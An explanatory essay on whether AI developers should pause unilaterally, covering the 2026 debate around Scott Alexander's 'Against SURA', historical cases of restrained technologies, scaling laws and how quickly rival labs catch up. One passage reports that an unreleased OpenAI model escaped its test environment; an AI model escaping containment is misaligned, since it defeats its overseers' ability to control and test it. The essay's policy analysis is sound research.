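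This answer doesn't directly rebut the first excuse, because if another bandit will replace anyone who drops out, dropping out saves no beans. Glover thought that people who appeal to replacement often overlook side effects, such as how a refusal might influence others. He also discussed a principle he took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can refuse to let it come through them. Someone who accepts this principle would refuse to build a dangerous system even if the refusal changed nothing.

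If the five companies in an industry each excuse themselves by saying that the other four would carry on, each may be right, but together they produce the entire outcome. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. His argument gives the five companies a reason to stop together, but it is less clear what one company should do if the others refuse.

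Careful AI developers usually make a different argument, that they would do the work more safely than whoever replaced them. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams accepted that a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, but thought this ignored George's commitments. The cases differ because George would slow the research by taking the job, while a careful company at the frontier may speed up AI development.

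### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

A heated online dispute over these questions began in November 2026 with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the character who supports a pause denies that anyone is demanding a unilateral one and promises to criticise anyone who does. The character quotes David Krueger, a speaker at protests for a pause, who wanted company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

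*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a position that Alexander thought was common by the end of October and named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Alexander describes it, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to continue. Their employees should resign, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI development without waiting for its rivals.

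Alexander prefers what he calls Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Researchers could use the time to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) or on enhancing human intelligence. Plan C applies if the world fails to agree on such a pause. The leading companies that care about alignment would pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest company that doesn't. During the pause, they would use AI systems just short of superintelligence to research alignment. Just before the other companies overtook them, they would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous but can't think of a better plan if Plan A fails. He objects that unilateral halts would sacrifice Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of Plan A.

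The idea of burning a lead is older than this dispute. In *Pause For Thought*, about a 2023 debate, Alexander noted that a single leading laboratory could in theory burn its lead without coordinating with anyone, and that some had promised to "with varying levels of believability".

In the replacement model, Plan C and a permanent halt can produce the same date. If the leader stops now and the follower's pace doesn't change, the capability arrives after 28 months. It also arrives after about 28 months if the leader continues to the brink and then spends its full 4 months on alignment. Alexander's case is strong under these assumptions, because a careful company builds the system and does its research with much better tools. But if the follower depends on the leader, an immediate halt delays the capability to month 34 or 35, so Plan C gives up six or seven months of delay. Plan C also depends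 on the company's willingness to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a global pause is the best option and that it may well not happen, which he considered Alexander's strongest point. But he thought a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He also doubted that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander says. Extreme versions of the unilateral strategy could harm Plan C, but he expected reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he was unsure. One of his objections is that advancing capabilities uses up time, which amounts to claiming that a leader speeds up the field. An early halt causes the most delay if that claim is true.

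The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argued that safety is expensive and that companies can invest in it only if they have a lead and some market power. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, so he would save the lead for later. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, which he thinks looks silly in hindsight.

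The race model supports Decker on the first point, since a leader with a narrow gap chooses less safety. The advice to wait depends more on the follower's pace. If a halt wouldn't change that pace, the leader gets the same 4 months whenever it stops, and might as well stop when the research is most useful. If the follower relies on the leader, stopping early gives the leader more time. Decker also assumes that the lead will last three years. He argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until it is solved would never end. That is a good objection to a pause with no other end date, but it doesn't apply to one that ends when the lead runs out.

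Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which he wrote with "medium confidence", he argued that the plan amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for racing. In both, the good side hurries to build something dangerous so that it has time to do good before the bad side catches up. Buterin invoked the golden rule and asked what would happen if everyone acted this way. People on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are right, so a strategy that is good only when the right side uses it gives the world little protection.

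The race model gives some support to this worry. If every team thinks it is the responsible one and dreads a rival's victory, enmity is high and all the teams take fewer precautions. But Buterin's argument does not show that the teams are equally careful. If one team really is much safer than the rest, the world is better off if that team wins, even though the others would say the same about themselves.

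Alexander replied that he had always put a mutual pause first, and that failing to get one is no reason to press the better side to surrender. In one of his comparisons, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he says that war is evil but he wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army. Pace answered with cases in which the supposedly better side creates the same danger as the worse one. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens builds its own militia to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards.

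The two sets of comparisons differ in whether they treat the careful developer's own product as a threat. Ukraine's army mostly endangers the invading army, but a superintelligence that a careful company failed to control would endanger everyone, as a careless company's would. Ukraine is the closer comparison if the careful company's risk is far lower than its rival's, such as 1 percent against 50, while Pace's militia is closer if the risks are similar, such as 20 percent against 25.

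### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the proposal. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a company that stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause itself, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and then works with other companies and governments to strengthen it. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training.

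This version limits how much of its lead the leader loses. In the replacement model, the leader is still 2 months ahead after a 2-month pause that nobody joins. If the pause also has a 10 percent chance of persuading all the important rivals to join a two-year halt, the average delay is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 24 = 4.2 months. That is about the same delay as if the leader left the race permanently and the follower's pace didn't change. Keeping staff on product work should also help the company keep its customers, so its rivals have less to gain from the pause.

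The result depends heavily on that 10 percent, which is a guess. If the chance is 1 percent, the average delay is only about 2.2 months. Others might also wait to see whether the company resumes before they join, and if they expect it to give up after 2 months, they have little reason to do anything. A longer pause would be more persuasive but would use up more of the company's lead.

Krueger's sequence avoids this problem because no developer stops until the others have agreed to. Irving doubts that companies would accept such a promise more readily than a unilateral pause, although they seem to give up less by making it. A company that has promised to stop if others do must judge whether they have really stopped from ambiguous evidence about their intentions, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. Stopping first is simpler to carry out, though riskier for the company.

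A pause that nobody joins may still be useful as practice. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that developing advanced AI safely requires progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when necessary for safety. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. A company that has paused once knows which teams have to stop and how to tell outsiders what it has done. It can pause more quickly in an emergency, when its remaining lead may be short.

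### How much lead there is to spend

Alexander's examples of a lead are six months for a single company and two months for a pair of companies acting together. Describing the actual race in the November essay on pacing, Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, which he called a very substantial delay in such a race.

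A company acting alone can therefore give up a few months of its lead at most, and probably less. In the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to give up when it matters. Companies also use up some of their lead before then, as Anthropic did with its delay. OpenAI did the same when it paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

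A company cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, so it does not know how long its lead is, and this uncertainty further shortens the lead it can use. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be 2 months or 6. The average is 4, but a company that plans to release its system just before being overtaken can safely wait only 2. With better information, it could wait the full 6 months when its lead is that long. In the race model, however, learning that a rival is close would tempt the leader to take more risks.

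A group could have more time. If all the American frontier companies paused together, their nearest remaining competitor would be Chinese, and by Amodei's estimate the group might have as much as 6 to 12 months. Plan C would therefore gain most of its time from persuading direct competitors to stop. Irving's pause is meant to include these same competitors, and a company that wants to carry out Plan C has good reason to find out well before the last moment whether they would join.

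## Historical cases of technologies restrained, abandoned or lost

Governments, companies and scientists have tried to stop many technologies before, and those attempts provide some evidence about whether competitors would join a halt or carry on. Some held for decades, while others collapsed within a few years. In a few cases, people unintentionally lost the ability to make something.

### Whether anyone can uninvent a technology

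*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to train, that knowledge would die with them. A state could still get the bomb back, but it would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore thought it largely wrong to say that the bomb can't be uninvented, which is a standard argument against nuclear disarmament. People now make much the same argument about AI.

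Some of the study's evidence comes from the original bomb project. MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, recounts that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plans for his laboratory at Los Alamos were for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was practical engineering that the physicists had underestimated, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at almost exactly the same moment.

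MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they did not trust these alone. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the size of the test explosion came within 25 percent of it. They also relied on judgement, which new designers acquired by working beside experienced ones and seeing how their designs performed in tests. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers. One had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft and given up.

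The spread of the atomic bomb is another test of whether written knowledge is enough to copy a technology quickly. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build a near copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain, which had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, took five years. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but had no bomb by 1991, about fifteen years after it started. A shortage of skilled people was one of its main problems.

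None of this evidence is conclusive, as the two researchers acknowledged. Some designers had a motive to stress the value of judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. They also worked on compact modern warheads, which leave much less room for error than crude bombs. The four or five years include the time it took to produce plutonium, so they don't show how long the design alone would have taken. And the first tests by the countries that followed the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if designing a bomb depends very heavily on personal contact.

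An American experiment in the 1960s also supports the opposite conclusion. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts considered workable. However, they never had to build it, and when they wanted to test an idea, laboratory staff told them what the result would be. The experiment showed that outsiders could find the explicit part of the knowledge, but experienced staff supplied some of the rest.

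MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore drew a limited conclusion. They had in mind a gap of perhaps two generations, and they expected reinvention to be easier than invention because everyone would know that the bomb works and people could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry. They compared tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a state trying to build a bomb and give inspectors more time to catch it. Governments would still have to control uranium and plutonium. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* calls disarmament ultimately a political problem. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea by treating disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

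Uninventing AI in this sense would require the whole field to stop for a generation or more. If only one developer halted, tacit knowledge would mainly affect who could replace it. A newcomer that had read every paper and downloaded every open model might still need years of practice with large training runs, much as Iraq did with its furnaces, but an established rival would not, because it already trains such models.

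### Fogbank

The United States lost some of its weapons knowledge by accident. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The government made it in the 1980s, kept few records of the process, and later dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76. By then almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

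*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the recovery. NNSA planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process. The factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not fix them in time, so NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The trouble cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on standby.

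Los Alamos later explained the fault in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article cited in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. The modern process cleaned the raw material more thoroughly than the old one and removed an impurity that Fogbank needed. Nobody in the 1980s seems to have realised that the impurity mattered, so better records might not have helped.

People disagree about how much lost expertise contributed to the delay. GAO mostly blamed management, because NNSA had identified the risk in 2000 but failed to carry out its plan to address it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation went further and denied that the report showed any lack of technical expertise. In answers the Center published, NNSA said retirements had made the job harder, but the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. An organisation can evidently lose a skill within twenty years.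 But NNSA recovered this one for about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion it expected to spend on the warhead programme, so a rich state that wants a lost technology back can probably get it.

### Five attempts to stop a technology

People still know how to make most of the technologies they have given up. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in Common Dreams, observes that people can abandon a bad idea without forgetting it.

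**Nuclear power in the United States.** American utilities ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s and then stopped. The government issued no construction permits for new reactors between 1979 and 2011, and the first reactor of the next round entered service in Georgia in 2023. Regulators had tightened the safety rules, and local groups fought individual plants. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities were cancelling orders well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

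Other countries kept building reactors. France built most of its own during those decades, and China later became the main builder. The United States stopped expanding nuclear power but kept its existing reactors, which still supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. AI Impacts adds that engineers who built fewer plants learned less about building them cheaply, so the restrictions held back the technology as well as its use.

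**Human reproductive cloning.** After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. The United States passed no federal ban, and the United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration. Even so, nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Researchers kept improving the method, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. Grace considers human cloning and genetic modification notable because countries have held back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks pursuing them would bring a competitive advantage. That advantage is doubtful for cloning, because most early attempts in animals failed, a cloned child would take twenty years to grow up, and few parents want one.

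**Supersonic passenger flight.** Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land two years later because of the noise. Britain and France continued with Concorde, and the Soviet Union with the Tupolev Tu-144. The Tupolev carried passengers for only about seven months. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines operated it in regular service. The United States had stopped alone while its rivals continued, but it lost very little because the gains turned out to be small. In 2025 an American start-up flew a supersonic prototype and President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so people may take up the technology again after half a century.

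**Biological weapons.** President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

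This is the best historical support for Amodei's prediction that authoritarian states would keep going. It also shows that a state can hide a large programme for two decades if its laboratories look like ordinary ones. The American halt was relatively easy because officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that believed advanced AI would decide a war could not tolerate a rival's cheating as easily.

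**Strong encryption.** Restraint clearly failed in this case, which involved software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, recounts that the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and used export rules to hold back its private development and use until 1996. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, his supporters had printed the program's code as a book, because the rules did not bar book exports and readers abroad could scan the pages. The rules did delay strong encryption in commercial products, since companies sold weaker versions overseas, but they could not keep it from people determined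 to have it.

### How researchers chose their cases

Several writers have collected such cases to show that restraint is more common than people assume. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

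In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause ended as planned the next year, when they met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. The government later relaxed those rules as the work proved safer than the biologists had feared.

Grace points out that people may leave a valuable discovery alone for years even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people usually think.

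The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reaches a similar view in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they gave up. Other examples include radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because abandoned projects leave few records, while people remember the failures of arms control. People also tend to assume in hindsight that unbuilt technologies could never have worked. Maas does not conclude that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

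Some of the examples are weak. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and held little energy. The larger problem is that both writers looked for cases of restraint, so their catalogues can prove that restraint happens but not how often attempts at it succeed. To estimate that, someone would have to list technologies that people tried to stop, and only then check what became of them.

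A catalogue on the other side, *The Futility of Prohibition* by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, has a similar flaw. It plots how long past bans lasted and finds that they have grown shorter. Shogun Japan, for example, outlawed guns for a century, and Ming China banned ocean exploration ships for three centuries. But the chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began thirty years before Kelly drew the chart could appear only if it had lasted less than thirty years, and the ban on biological weapons, which is still in force, could not appear at all. Recent bans would therefore look shorter even if they were lasting as long as the old ones.

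AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to benefit substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. That excludes Concorde, which lost money. The project's catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains only three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It lists eleven more as plausible but unexamined.

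Even in those three, the strength of the temptation is uncertain. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could provide benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for perhaps a thousandth of that amount, but the benefits would be spread across the world and whoever paid for it could not collect them. The group considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

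### Which features go with restraint

Despite those weaknesses, the five attempts are worth comparing on four features. Restraint should be easier when outsiders can see the facilities, when only a few suppliers can provide what the work needs, when private buyers have little interest in the product, and when people consider the work shameful.

| Technology | Visible facilities | Few suppliers | Weak private demand | Stigma | Result |
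|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Construction stopped for decades, but continued abroad |
| Human cloning | No | Partly | Yes | Strong | Restraint has held worldwide |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the price | Some | The US stopped first, and the others by 2003 |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Strong | The US stopped, and the Soviet Union cheated |
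| Strong encryption | No | No | No | None | Restraint failed |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Yes, for chips | No | Weak | Undecided |

Five cases cannot establish a rule, but comparing cloning with encryption is informative. A laboratory could hide either kind of work. Restraint held for cloning, which few people wanted and most found repugnant, but failed for encryption, which banks, companies and private citizens all had good reason to use.

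The feature of frontier AI that most favours restraint is its small number of suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its verification plans largely on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. Visibility is a less clear advantage. Large data centres are hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that one training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is unmistakable.

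Private demand makes AI harder to give up. Maas notes that states and companies have found it easier to give up technologies that promised an uncertain payoff after a long development, with nothing to sell in the meantime. AI developers earn money from each model while they work on the next. Supporters of a ban give a partial answer in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. They say a ban on developing more powerful AI could leave today's chatbots in place, and they doubt that the public is clamouring for what would come next. They may be right about the public, but the companies and their investors clearly want more powerful AI.

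Stigma is weak too, although it could change quickly. Climate scientists kept geoengineering research rare for decades by treating it as taboo, and after the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work on AI, because so many people have already built careers in it. An accident might have more effect. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of medical experiments still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But after a disaster, the public may reject a whole technology when better safety rules would have been enough, or accept safety rules when the technology should have been rejected.

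Military value also makes a technology harder to restrain. In the online discussion *What does it take to ban a thing*, one commenter expects governments to be least willing to ban a technology that is already established, highly profitable and militarily irreplaceable. AI is established and profitable, and many governments expect it to become militarily irreplaceable.

### Software that copies freely and pays better

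Sceptics reply that these precedents tell us little, because AI is software and its rewards are larger. Encryption seems to support the point about software, but it was hard to control for two reasons. It was easy to copy, and one programmer could write PGP on an ordinary computer, so the government had no expensive step to watch or block. Training a frontier model is such a step. The encryption precedent therefore applies to models that people can already download, while new training runs are more like nuclear construction.

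AI may come to resemble nuclear construction less over time, however. Reactors have not become dramatically cheaper, whereas Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. If Ball is right, a ban on training above a fixed level of capability would become harder to enforce every year, and there is little reason to expect it to last for decades, as the pause in American reactor construction did.

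The rewards also differ in kind. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, and utilities could not charge the people who breathed it. AI developers can charge their customers directly, and AI Impacts expects them to capture more of the value than reactor builders could. The sceptics seem right on this point, and the precedents probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

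Grace answers that people have no economic incentive to build a machine that would destroy them, but this would restrain developers only if they recognised the danger in time. Even with the supersonic airliner, which was only a poor investment, Britain and France took more than a decade to recognise the problem.

The cases also differ in how much continued development the world could tolerate. Two nuclear plants create roughly twice the risk of one, so a country that halves its construction roughly halves the danger. AI Impacts warns that a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone, and then even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would be inadequate. This is a serious objection to relying on a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a halt meant only to buy time while the countries that carry on are well behind.

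## How quickly other developers reproduce frontier capability

If one developer halted, how quickly the others caught up would depend partly on how much of the method they already knew, and much of it has been published.

### The published scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or compute. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, now argues that the formula for powerful AI is too simple to keep from spreading.

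In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of model parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the error added by having a finite model and finite data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

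DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Suppose a developer has ten times as much compute. Kaplan's team would have put most of the increase into a larger model, but Hoffmann's team advised increasing the model and the data in roughly equal proportion, so each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, the formula gives the following losses.

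| | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |

The loss falls by less than 3 percent, but the part a developer can reduce falls by a third. The formula does not predict which new abilities come with a lower loss. Its main use is planning. A company can fit the curve to small, cheap training runs and estimate what a very expensive run will achieve before paying for it.

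The constants in this example come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed the data from DeepMind's published plots and found that DeepMind's reported formula did not fit them. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify the narrow margins of error it reported, and it had probably made fewer than 500. The corrected fit agreed with the advice that DeepMind had reached by two other methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that advice. Outsiders therefore understood the formula well enough to correct it using only the published plots.

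### What the formulas leave out

Nobody could build a frontier model from these equations alone. *D* is the number of tokens and doesn't measure their quality, yet developers put great effort into choosing, cleaning and generating data. The constants hold only for one kind of model and one kind of data, so each developer has to fit its own. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers often leave out details that others would need to reproduce their work, and that small choices in how they fit the laws can change their conclusions.

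The formulas also describe only pre-training. Since 2024, much of developers' progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. Developers also need engineers who can keep a large training run going, a skill learned mostly by doing it. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

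Companies also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mixture of training data, but OpenAI withheld all of these from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

The best evidence that followers lack part of the leaders' methods is how much compute they use on experiments. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would not need most of those experiments if they could copy the leaders' methods.

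Secrets still get out, because researchers change employers and talk to each other, and others can work backwards from what a model does. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company takes the lead with a new approach, then the rest identify it, reproduce it and catch up. The announcement itself helps rivals by showing that the approach works and is worth funding. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, even though DeepMind had disclosed little by then.

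### How long followers took in the past

Outsiders had rebuilt GPT-2 within months, but GPT-3 took much more work. Ben Cottier traced efforts to reproduce it in a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. DeepMind finished training a comparable model, Gopher, in December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Researchers could not download a model of similar size until May 2022, when Meta offered them OPT-175B. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's design, so Cottier attributed the delay mainly to the cost of compute and a shortage of people who had trained models on that scale.

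OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's published scores a year later, and Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model in the same class, 16 months after GPT-4.

OpenAI's next large advance spread much faster. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI explained little about the training and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and published its method. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

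Secrecy evidently did not protect o1 for long, perhaps because its advantage came from a new technique that developers could add to a model they already had. DeepSeek had released such a model, V3, in December 2024. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to Epoch AI's data, and made up most of the total for R1. Matching GPT-4, by contrast, required a much larger training run. But DeepSeek may not have developed R1 independently. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

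Newcomers have also moved quickly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote in November 2025 that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly match the best open-weight models (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some had started work only after DeepSeek's success. This suggests that newcomers do not need years of practice, although these companies were catching up with models whose weights and methods DeepSeek and others had published, and several were large technology firms with experienced engineers.

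### The gaps in 2026

If one American company halted, another American company would most likely take its place, and the gaps between the leading ones are very small. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models within two weeks of each other that scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6. These differences are smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is several points.

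The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger, averaging four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model passes if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of the resampled results. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

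Even the stricter figure is probably too short for judging the effect of a halt. Epoch AI counts from the last day the frontier was at a given level, but the delay from a halt depends on when a leader first reached that level. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, just above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

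According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and found it about eight months behind.

CAISI used a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. It then finds the scores that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

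On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen. On one of these, where models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90 and 96 percent. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

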